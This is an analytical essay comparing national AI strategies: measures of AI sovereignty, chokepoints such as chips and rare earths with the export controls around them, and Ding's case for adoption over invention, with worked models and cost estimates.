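A country that wants a reserve needs to know how much of its AI would still work after a cutoff. In *AI Sovereignty*, Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle propose one set of measures for a country's total AI power and another for the share that comes from its own sources. They measure power by total compute and the number of frontier models the country can use, counted for the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. They measure sovereignty by the domestic share of compute and of models, each as a fraction between 0 and 1.

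Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power. A country that buys excellent foreign fighters and flies them from an ally's airfields has a strong air force until the ally stops sending parts or closes the runways.

Suppose country A uses 100 units of compute and owns 20 of them, while country B uses 30 units and owns them all. A's sovereignty in compute, the share it owns, is 20/100 = 0.2, and B's is 30/30 = 1. A has more than three times as much compute as B, but if foreign suppliers cut both countries off, A would have 20 units and B would still have 30.

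A may still have made the better choice. If it lost its foreign compute a tenth of the time, it would have 92 units on average. Its average would fall below B's 30 only if it was cut off more than seven-eighths of the time. The case for sovereignty therefore has to rest on when cutoffs happen and how much damage they do, rather than on average compute. A supplier is most likely to use its power in a crisis, when A needs the compute most. And a hospital whose systems fail one day in ten loses far more than a tenth of their value.

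The example also shows a problem with using a fraction. If A gave up all its foreign compute, its score would rise from 0.2 to 1, even though it would be weaker than before. It would be more useful to compare A's own compute with what its essential services need. A can survive a cutoff if they need 15 units but not if they need 25, and its score is 0.2 in both cases.

Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and plan to refine them with a computer simulation. They also note that on 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and that the damage there and at a third site in Bahrain caused outages across the region. Domestic compute may protect a country from a US government order, but it won't protect it from drones. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) allows for this by judging 12 countries and blocs separately on autonomy (control over AI) and resilience (the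 ability to keep it going).

### How open a country should be

Foreign AI brings benefits as well as risks, so a government has to decide how much of it to accept. Singh and Sengupta (2025), who work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, model this decision mathematically in *Sovereign AI*. In their model, a planner divides a limited budget among four pillars and chooses how open the country should be.

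The pillars are data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), which covers local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the country's sovereignty is their weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Spending on a pillar has diminishing returns, so the planner should fund each one until the next rupee would buy the same amount of sovereignty in any of them.

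Data and compute are also more useful together. Singh and Sengupta add a bonus of θ × D × C to the score for models, where D is data, C is compute and θ measures how strongly the two work together. If θ is 0.5, a country with 0.8 for data and 0.1 for compute gets a bonus of 0.04, while a country with the same total split evenly gets about 0.10. They worry that India is buying chips and collecting data without connecting the two, and could end up with expensive machines that are barely used.

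Openness, O, runs from 0 for a country that shuts itself off to 1 for one that is fully connected to foreign suppliers and researchers. The planner wants to make this total as large as possible:

W = αS + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the importance of sovereignty relative to the benefits of openness. The middle term represents those benefits, which depend on g and k. The logarithm makes each further step towards openness add less than the one before. The last term is the loss from exposure, where p is the loss per unit of openness and λ is the country's aversion to risk.

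Since S does not depend on O, only the last two terms matter for choosing openness. A little more openness adds benefits at the rate (1 − α)gk/(1 + kO) and costs at the rate λp. The best level is where the two are equal:

(1 − α)gk/(1 + kO) = λp

Solving for O gives:

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

If the answer is below 0, the best choice is 0, and if it is above 1, the best choice is 1.

If α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.8, the best level of openness is O* = 0.5/0.8 − 0.25 = 0.375. A government that cares more about sovereignty, with α = 0.7, should choose 0.125. At α = 0.8 or more, it should cut itself off completely.

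But if the government with α = 0.7 negotiates better contracts and halves p to 0.4, its best level of openness rises from 0.125 to 0.5. In this example, safer terms matter more than the change in priorities did. Singh and Sengupta similarly advise India to keep foreign research partnerships and imported chips, but to run AI for sensitive public services at home, write exit terms into contracts and have domestic fallbacks for critical work. They also want India to monitor its models after launch, because updates and links to outside services can gradually make a domestic model dependent on foreigners.

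Nobody has measured g, k, λ or p, so no country can use the model to work out how open it should be. The strength of the bonus for combining data and compute and the rate at which money turns into capability are also unknown. Singh and Sengupta assume that α is about 0.7 for India and suggest that ministries, states, academics and civil society groups score the weights. Only the cost of public funds has an estimate behind it, from a 1987 study which found that raising one rupee of revenue costs India's economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. Dividing that range by 0.7 gives 2.2 to 3.1, the threshold that the return on sovereignty spending would have to exceed.

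Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation and complete openness are rarely best. That is plausible, but their formula doesn't prove it, since some values of the unmeasured parameters give 0 or 1, the two extremes. The model also treats reliance on one foreign supplier the same as equal reliance on five, unless the planner adjusts p by hand. The number of suppliers is one of the few things most governments can change quickly.

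### Can a country be independent?

Critics of AI sovereignty say most countries can't achieve it. Tanner and colleagues examine the stack layer by layer and conclude that controlling all of it is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Chatham House thinks even the United States and China can't be fully self-sufficient.

The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* makes the objection most forcefully. The United States is spending nearly $12 billion to reproduce Taiwan's advanced chipmaking in Arizona, with TSMC running the project. Even when all the Arizona factories are finished, their chips will be a generation behind those made in Taiwan. China has spent $150 billion, partly on trying to copy Dutch lithography machines, and remains several generations behind. In both cases, the leaders keep learning while others try to copy them.

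Training costs create the same difficulty for models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a government that budgets for today's frontier but takes three years to prepare will face a cost almost fourteen times as high.

The Forum article also argues that full sovereignty would be undesirable even if a country could achieve it, because specialisation across borders made the industry so fast. It advises countries to become indispensable at something instead. Tanner and colleagues add that "sovereign AI" can be an excuse for protectionism, and that some governments could use it to control their own citizens.

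Brookings argued in September 2026 that partial control is enough, while accepting, with a quotation from Tanner and colleagues, that no middle power can control the whole stack. Under its proposal for "modular sovereignty", countries would keep some capacity of their own in the most important layers and make sure they could move their work between suppliers. They would continue to buy American technology and use Chinese open-weight models where those were safe and cheap. The aim is to prevent any single supplier from stopping everything at once.

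South Korea's record suggests that a middle power can at least make respectable models. The research group Epoch AI classed eight South Korean models as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, although Brookings says the Korean ones don't match the best.

Brookings admits that its plan has two large gaps, in chips and in funding. Japan's Noetra project, which it recommends as a starting point, will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American law. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips and developing simpler ones at home to run finished models, but doesn't expect this to close the gap in compute. The plan also needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could supply only tens of billions. Brookings would make up some of the difference through government purchasing, and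 notes that EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and construction. Most of that spending has nothing to do with AI, so the plan could draw on much less.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both see sovereignty as a matter of degree and want countries to diversify their suppliers and make systems easier to move. Tanner and colleagues are more concerned about wasted and duplicated investment, while the September report emphasizes the risk of waiting too long.

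The feasibility objection is strongest for chips and the machines that make them. But a country that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has, perhaps for years, while it can lose access to a model on a foreign company's computers within a day. This loss is also the easiest to prepare for, because the country can run another model on machines it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think most states can control how they run and deploy AI, along with their data and rules, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A modest reserve model therefore seems worth having even for a country that will never make an advanced chip, provided the model is good enough for the work that can't stop.

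## The case for geopolitical position

A reserve model helps a country after a supplier has cut it off. A country that could do the supplier equal harm may never need one, because the supplier has good reason not to cut it off. People who put geopolitical position first want this kind of protection. They think a country's power in AI depends on who needs it, whom it can safely refuse, and who will side with it. A country with no frontier model can still be strong if the makers of frontier models can't do without it.

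### How a network becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that in many global networks a few members, or hubs, gain far more connections than the rest and keep them. They were disputing a more optimistic view of globalisation held by liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had argued that economic ties discourage coercion by making countries depend on one another, and that lopsided ties tend to even out.

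Hubs grow for ordinary commercial reasons. Newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a messaging system becomes more useful as more people join it. After that, leaving is hard unless everyone else leaves too. SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. American and European banks had built it partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to one New York bank.

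The panopticon effect is Farrell and Newman's term for a state's power to watch the traffic through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. They call the state's power to shut others out of the hub the chokepoint effect. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and it made extensive plans to use that monopoly against its enemies' economies.

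To gather information through a hub or cut others off from it, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no legal means of cutting other countries off the internet. The United States could do both with SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, but only if its European allies agreed.

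The theory fits some layers of AI better than others. Cloud providers and companies that sell access to models over the internet are much like SWIFT, because customers' information passes through their machines and they can cut customers off at once. A maker of lithography machines is more like an ordinary seller without competitors. It can't easily watch what customers do with the machines, and if sales stop, customers keep the ones they have, though they will eventually need spare parts. Farrell and Newman treat reliance on a single foreign seller as a separate and older source of power, and mention supply chains only as an area where similar processes seem to operate. Most of AI's chokepoints depend on this older source of power, so a cutoff takes longer to do harm than a financial sanction does.

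### Who holds each chokepoint

These are the main holders in six layers of the AI stack and their nearest substitutes. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

| Layer | Main holder | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | AMD and Google (United States); Huawei (China) |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None for the most advanced chips; Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older ones |
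| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States); SMIC (China) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (United States) |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | Alibaba and Huawei (China); smaller European firms |
| Rare-earth refining | Chinese refiners | Lynas (Australia) and MP Materials (United States) |

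A customer that switches suppliers may still depend on the same country. A French bank that replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's, or Amazon's cloud with Microsoft's, still depends on American export policy. Chatham House finds that most countries rely almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing, and calls Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at an alternative, "troubled".

The US government also has leverage over most of the foreign companies in the table. It can block ASML's supply of American parts, and it has long applied its semiconductor controls to foreign goods made with American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended these controls to some high-bandwidth memory. Such rules are still much easier to enforce with allies' help, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their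 own controls on chipmaking equipment. Rare-earth refining is the only chokepoint in the table over which the United States has little leverage.

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, since electricity could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold weather that reduces the energy data centres need. But a company that can't get electricity in Finland can build in Sweden. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers from their theory for a similar reason. Energy will probably attract data centres to these countries without giving their governments much power to refuse anyone.

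### American controls on chips

The US government has been closing gaps in its controls on AI chips for China since it introduced them in October 2022. It updated them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In November 2023 it began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance in May 2026 telling exporters that they still needed these licences.

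In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls on advanced chips going to China. Until then, officials had refused export licences by default. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, they would now review applications for some chips case by case, if the exporter could show that the United States had enough supply and that an independent American tester had checked the chips. The change covered the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running models.

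Beijing then became the obstacle. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies needed more and more computing power. About 600,000 H200s were awaiting shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland, while several major internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced without explanation that the company had stopped shipping the chips.

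A day earlier, the United States had tightened its export rules again. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions themselves. The new rule also formally ended the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which the Commerce Department had announced in 2025 it would not enforce. The department did not replace the scheme until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

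The United States controlled the chips throughout, so the weakness was in the institutions that were supposed to use that control. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department is in charge of export controls. Four agencies had also wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Commerce had not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. President Trump described the dispute as one between an official who wanted to be friendly with China and one who "wants to have a blowup with China", and found both views acceptable.

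The controls clearly give Washington something to bargain with. Whether they have made Chinese models fall further behind is a separate question.

### China's controls on minerals

In April 2025, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October it announced controls on five more rare earths and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that this copies the American method of controlling semiconductor exports.

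China suspended the October controls for a year after trade talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. The April licences remain in force. China also restricts gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials with uses in chips and weapons. According to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, China has suspended its ban on selling them to the United States until 27 January but still refuses to supply the American military.

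AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a wide-ranging deal after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales also followed a summit with Xi. The timing suggests that China's minerals helped it win access to American chips, although Nvidia had lobbied for that access for months.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. If China's minerals did help, China gained an advantage in AI by threatening mineral supplies to car and missile factories. A country's position in AI therefore depends partly on industries that have little to do with AI, so a list of AI chokepoints will miss some of the country's leverage.

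### Meta's attempt to buy Manus

China has also stopped AI technology from leaving. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion.

China barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement and told the companies to withdraw from it, Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By September, Manus was independent again under its original team, according to TechNode.

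The law firm O'Melveny concludes that a Chinese company can't escape Beijing's scrutiny by moving abroad if its core technology, founders or research have links to mainland China. It notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a legal entity, apparently so that the company's address would not matter.

China could block the sale of Manus because it had authority over people and could keep them in the country. Unlike with rare earths, it did not control anything that Meta or the United States needed, so it could demand little in return. Blocking the sale may also lead future founders to leave China before they build a company whose sale it would want to block.

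### Four strategies for middle powers

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends that middle powers choose among specialising, aligning with a superpower, pooling resources and hedging.

The Netherlands has specialised through ASML. A country that wants to do the same has to guess which niches will matter in the 2030s, concentrate its money on one or two of them, and keep foreigners from buying the resulting companies. Chatham House admits that nobody knows which companies will be the next ASML or TSMC.

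The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States. It gave up its hopes of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build giant data centres. It offered capital, energy and a useful location, and got investment and access to advanced models in return. A country that aligns itself this way may have to adopt its partner's standards and forgo the rival bloc's technology. It also depends on the partner staying willing to supply it. That dependence looked riskier after the June 2026 order to Anthropic than it had in February, when Chatham House published its paper.

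European Union members share supercomputers, research programmes and rules. This makes it harder for an outsider to isolate one member, but it requires the members to trust one another and stick to joint decisions. They also may not gain much independence. The EU is putting 20 billion euros into its network of "AI factories", about a twentieth of the money planned for Stargate, and its members still depend on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

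Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips and American clouds while also working with domestic firms such as SoftBank on telecommunications and paying for Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging requires engineers who can make systems from several countries work together, and officials who notice when one supplier is becoming impossible to leave. It can also make every supplier suspicious, especially in defence.

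Countries can combine these strategies. Japan hedges as a customer, and its policy of "strategic indispensability" is a form of specialisation. Of the four strategies, only specialising makes other countries depend on the country that adopts it. Aligning, pooling and hedging mostly improve the terms on which a country depends on others.

### Why leverage can fail

A government that uses a chokepoint gives everyone else a reason to build around it. Britain's control of undersea cables led Germany to develop wireless communication, an example that Farrell and Newman take from the historian Heidi Tworek. Jensen Huang makes the same argument about chips, warning that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

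Huang's company profits from sales to China, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong support the argument. China could have bought chips its companies wanted, but it refused most of them. It was apparently willing to accept slower progress for a while so that its own chipmakers would have customers. Once a buyer thinks like this, relaxing the controls won't restore the old dependence.

A country may also depend for its defence on the partner it wants to pressure. After the United States and China, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold the strongest chokepoints in AI, and all three rely on American protection. Taiwan could badly damage American AI companies by withholding chips, but it would risk losing the ally it most needs against China. Such countries can use their leverage against China at Washington's request much more easily than against Washington itself, as the American pressure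 on the Dutch over ASML shows.

Their leverage still has some value. America's need for Taiwanese chips gives it one reason to defend Taiwan, and a supplier can ask for investment, higher prices or better terms without threatening to stop deliveries. But that reason to defend Taiwan will weaken if TSMC's factories in Arizona succeed. China has no American protection to lose, so it is much freer to use its chokepoint.

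### How long replacement takes

Replacing a chokepoint supplier can take so long that the supplier keeps some leverage for years after first using it. Suppose a buyer has 6 months of stock and needs 60 months to build a replacement. A sudden cutoff would leave it short for 60 − 6 = 54 months. If the supplier threatens a cutoff and carries it out two years later, the buyer can use those 24 months to build, and will be short for 60 − 24 − 6 = 30 months. The supplier loses almost half its leverage by making the threat early, but keeps the rest.

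Chips are the clearest case for geopolitical position. Four years after the first American export controls, Nvidia could still sell $2.4 billion worth of older chips to China in a single quarter. Huawei still produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and the companies China is trying to catch up with keep improving.

Rare earths are hard to replace too. According to figures in Global Rift, China still dominates refining some twenty months after the April 2025 controls. Chinese shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute in 2010. Japan then helped finance the Australian producer Lynas and built up stocks, but a decade later it still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

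But refining is an older and more settled technology than advanced chipmaking. A new refinery only has to match what Chinese plants do now, at a price that customers or governments will pay. China may therefore lose its hold on minerals before the Netherlands loses its hold on lithography, even though China is much freer to use its leverage.

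## The case for adoption, and the dispute over whose models to adopt

A country can control a chokepoint and train its own models, but still gain little from AI if its factories, hospitals and ministries hardly use it. People who put adoption first think the usual measures of AI power leave this out. They believe a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful by spreading through its economy.

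Jeffrey Ding has developed this view most fully, in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and in shorter pieces for policymakers. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee to judge a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, separately from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread breakthroughs through the economy. The two usually go together, because inventors get a head start and outsiders struggle to pick up unwritten know-how. But countries also borrow a great deal, and Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

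### Machine tools and ordinary engineers

An older theory explains the rise of great powers through leading sectors, the few new industries that grow fastest in each era. The country that dominates these industries early earns large profits and pulls ahead of its rivals.

Ding thinks general-purpose technologies work differently. They keep improving for a long time, are used in most industries, and depend on further inventions by those industries. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) gives the example of electricity, which raised productivity with the help of better power generation, reorganised factories and new appliances such as washing machines.

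If a new industry makes up 3% of the economy and doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 3%. A technology that raises productivity by only 10% across industries that make up 60% of the economy adds 6%. The second gain is slower to arrive and harder to notice, because it comes from thousands of firms that few people think of as high-tech.

Between 1870 and 1914 the American economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's. Ding finds that the United States owed its rise to being better than its rivals at putting machine tools to use in almost every branch of industry. These tools let factories make interchangeable parts, so workers no longer had to file each piece to fit. Leading-sector theory would instead credit dominance of the main inventions in electricity and chemicals, the new industries of the time. However, one country's growth over forty years has many causes, and there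 have been only three industrial revolutions on which to test either explanation.

Ding argues that some countries spread a technology faster than others mainly because of their ordinary engineers. These engineers fit a general technology to a particular mill, bank or hospital, and most will never publish a paper. A country needs many of them, as well as close links between universities and firms so that methods and problems pass in both directions. Ding therefore wants the United States to spend more on community colleges, applied technology centres and advisers who visit small businesses. He complains that Washington usually responds to any strategic technology by putting more money into research.

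Some wider evidence supports the theory. Ding cites a study in which research spending and patenting rates predicted later productivity less well than measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread. Analysts who looked mainly at inventions also overestimated the Soviet Union's postwar technological strength.

Ding limits the theory to long-run economic growth. He accepts that inventing first may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains, although an army can be first to field a weapon and still be slow to get it to most of its units. The theory is about economic power, which takes longer to build, so it doesn't refute people who worry about a sudden advantage in cyber attack or about chokepoints.

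### China's weakness

China ranked close to the United States in innovation in 2020 but well behind it in diffusion. Ding divided the measures in that year's Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking from a United Nations agency, into those that reflect innovation and those that reflect diffusion. China's average world ranking was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, while the American averages were 11.9 and 26.9. Some of China's lower ranking for diffusion probably reflects the choice of measures, since the United States also ranked 15 places lower for diffusion than for innovation. But the gap between the two countries was still about 20 places for diffusion, compared with about 2 for innovation.

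Ding also counted universities where at least one researcher had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021 China had 29 and the United States had 159. This is an odd way to count places that train ordinary engineers, who can learn from teachers who publish nothing. Papers written jointly by academic and company researchers are a better sign of the links Ding cares about, and between 2015 and 2019 the United States produced more than twice as many of these in AI as China.

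Chinese government policy explains part of the gap. Internet censorship and rules that keep data inside the country have made it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services. Security concerns have made large state-owned companies hesitant to put their data in anyone's cloud. Draft regulations in April 2023 would have made AI developers verify that their training data was true, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet, though Beijing later relaxed some provisions. Ding also describes a Chinese media report that companies weren't using large models because the models did badly at specialised industrial tasks and cost too much to adapt, and because buyers couldn't tell which was best.

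China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, though Ding treats them as exceptions. But both spread through a few very large organisations, and AI might spread the same way if a handful of Chinese platforms build it into services that businesses already use.

The main problem with Ding's case is that its figures are old. China's cloud adoption rate was less than half of America's in 2018, and by 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. Ding's most recent adoption figures come from an April 2024 survey of six countries, which found that 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese used ChatGPT daily, and that many respondents had tried such tools only once or twice. The survey shows that adoption started slowly in rich democracies too, but none of these figures can show whether American, Chinese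 or Japanese companies are ahead at the end of 2026, when a Chinese firm that never moved to the cloud can download a capable open-weight model.

Ding's judgments about innovation have been less reliable. In 2023 he told the Senate that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", and that the American lead should last. By November 2024 he wrote that some Chinese models beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. This mistake doesn't weaken his theory, because if a rival can close a gap of years that quickly, countries can't count on a long advantage from inventing a technology and have more reason to concentrate on adopting it.

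### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Unlike machine tools, which can make better machine tools but can't design them, AI can help design its successors, so a lead in AI might last longer than any inventor's lead in the past. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered when a few months' head start would matter outside AI companies. If American AI finds a new material three months before European AI does, but products made from it take 24 months to reach the market, the head start hardly matters. It matters more if factories are so automated that companies can build, test and improve a product within weeks, or if the first to discover something can patent it.

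The effect depends on how long a generation of products lasts. If a generation lasts 24 months, a company that is always three months ahead has the newest product to itself about 13% of the time (3 months out of 24). If a generation lasts four months, it does so 75% of the time. Ding's theory fits long generations much better than short ones. Most industries still have long generations, because companies have to build plants, run safety trials and train staff.

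Suppliers also couldn't take earlier technologies back. A British factory that bought an American machine tool could keep running it whatever Washington decided, and its engineers would still know how it worked. The 93% estimate is about this kind of lasting knowledge. A company that uses a frontier model over the internet doesn't learn how to make one, and the supplier can stop the service at any moment. The better a country has become at adopting AI in this way, the more it stands to lose if the service is cut off.

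Supporters of adoption can answer that a cutoff doesn't destroy everything a country has learned. Its firms would still have clean data, reorganised offices and staff who know which jobs to give to a machine, and they could use these with another model. That is true if they can get another model that is good enough. Whether adoption alone is safe therefore depends partly on the same facts about second-best models as the case for sovereignty does.

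Unlike electricity, which couldn't wire a factory, AI can write much of the software that connects it to a business, and Ding's theory doesn't yet account for this further difference. If AI does this work, China's shortage of AI specialists, which its labour ministry has put at 5 million, would hold the country back less. The other obstacles Ding identifies, such as censorship and state companies' fear of sharing data, would remain. In April 2025 Ding still expected AI's spread through the economy to take decades, and told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the United States was better placed to manage it.

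### Importing the best models

Ding writes mostly about the United States and China, but the argument is more attractive to countries that can't train frontier models. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, January 2026), published by the Tony Blair Institute, advises governments to spread AI widely instead of trying to own every model and data centre. It counts access to the best models as part of sovereignty, because a country without them would come to depend on countries that have them. It also suggests that governments pool demand across the economy, since suppliers will favour countries that promise large and steady orders.

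In February, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in the race to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht gives three reasons why the AI has to be frontier AI. He expects competition to become so tight that firms with slightly worse models will lose business, as in high-speed trading, where firms already pay enormous sums to be microseconds faster. He also expects governments to have to process floods of regulatory filings and legal challenges written with AI. Finally, he expects attackers to have models close to the frontier, so defenders will need them too. Only the third reason seems to require the best models. Few businesses depend on advantages as small as a trading firm's, and a planning office that receives ten times as many objections needs competent AI but isn't competing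 with the people who wrote them.

Leicht is harsher about national champions such as France's Mistral. He worries that they fail slowly. A minister who has put a few hundred million euros into one will keep hoping for another year, and will be tempted to make public offices and companies use its products in the meantime. Leicht complains that French civil servants already spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log into a domestic video-call service before giving up and phoning.

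He distinguishes three things that could go wrong for a country that imports AI:

- A supplier might raise its prices or reserve its best models for others. The remedy is competition, which requires software that lets a firm replace one model with another.
- Suppliers might deliver less AI than a country needs, because they are short of computing power or want to push up prices. A country can't stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, so it should buy from data centres in several places and have some of its own.
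- A foreign government might end access altogether. Against this Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a fallback model somewhat behind the frontier, perhaps shared among European allies.

He also wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with AI developers that cover government use and set conditions for private firms. These contracts would help most with prices and least with a cutoff, since a company ordered by its own government to stop serving a foreign customer will obey.

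### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 11 June 2026) is a fictional scenario in which a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors describe what they think will happen if Europe carries on as it is. In the scenario, France and Germany propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. A powerful open-weight model then sets off a wave of ransomware, and the organisations that had already switched to weaker European models suffer most. The wave eases only when the United States and China ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones.

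In the story, computing power is so scarce by 2029 that Washington rations AI by country. Most of Europe is put in the second tier and gets half its previous allocation from American cloud companies. In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers for their floor space and industrial data, and turns the plants into robot factories. The story ends in 2031, when the United States issues an ultimatum for control of ASML, the only asset Europe still has that everyone needs.

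The scenario comes with five recommendations. Europe should build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity with American companies that guarantee it access to their models in return. It should form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It should also concentrate on robotics and industrial AI, offer voters a hopeful account of what AI could do, and reform its labour markets to resemble Denmark's, where firms can dismiss workers easily and the state pays for retraining and income support.

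That last recommendation belongs to the adoption view. Leicht made the same case to Reed, with illustrative numbers. If a country forbids layoffs, its unemployment might stay at 5% for a year or two, then jump to 15% when its firms fail against competitors that use AI fully. A flexible country would go through the disruption earlier, with unemployment of perhaps 6 to 10% for a time, but would keep its firms. Nobody has tested this argument for AI, and it depends on there being other jobs for people to move into.

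Within days of the scenario's publication, Washington ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its newest models. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* noted that nothing of the kind happens in the scenario before 2029. The order is good evidence that access can end suddenly, but no evidence for the scenario's later chapters, which depend on a long series of other things going wrong. The motive was also different from the one in the scenario, where Washington rations a scarce good among its allies. According to Leicht, Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home when it acted in June, and gave no serious thought to its allies.

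### What an allied frontier model would cost

The order made Leicht reconsider a plan he had dismissed, in which allied democracies would build a frontier model together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
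| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The largest is about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. At the usual price of nearly $40 billion a gigawatt, this would cost $200–240 billion, but Leicht assumes the allies would pay more because they are inexperienced and would be entering a crowded market. He calls his numbers informed guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude, so the true cost might be several times higher or lower.

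Leicht's half-trillion-dollar plan would spend $125 billion a year, far less than the more than $700 billion Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. But those companies already have customers, while finance ministries would have to borrow to fund Leicht's project without a clear market for its product.

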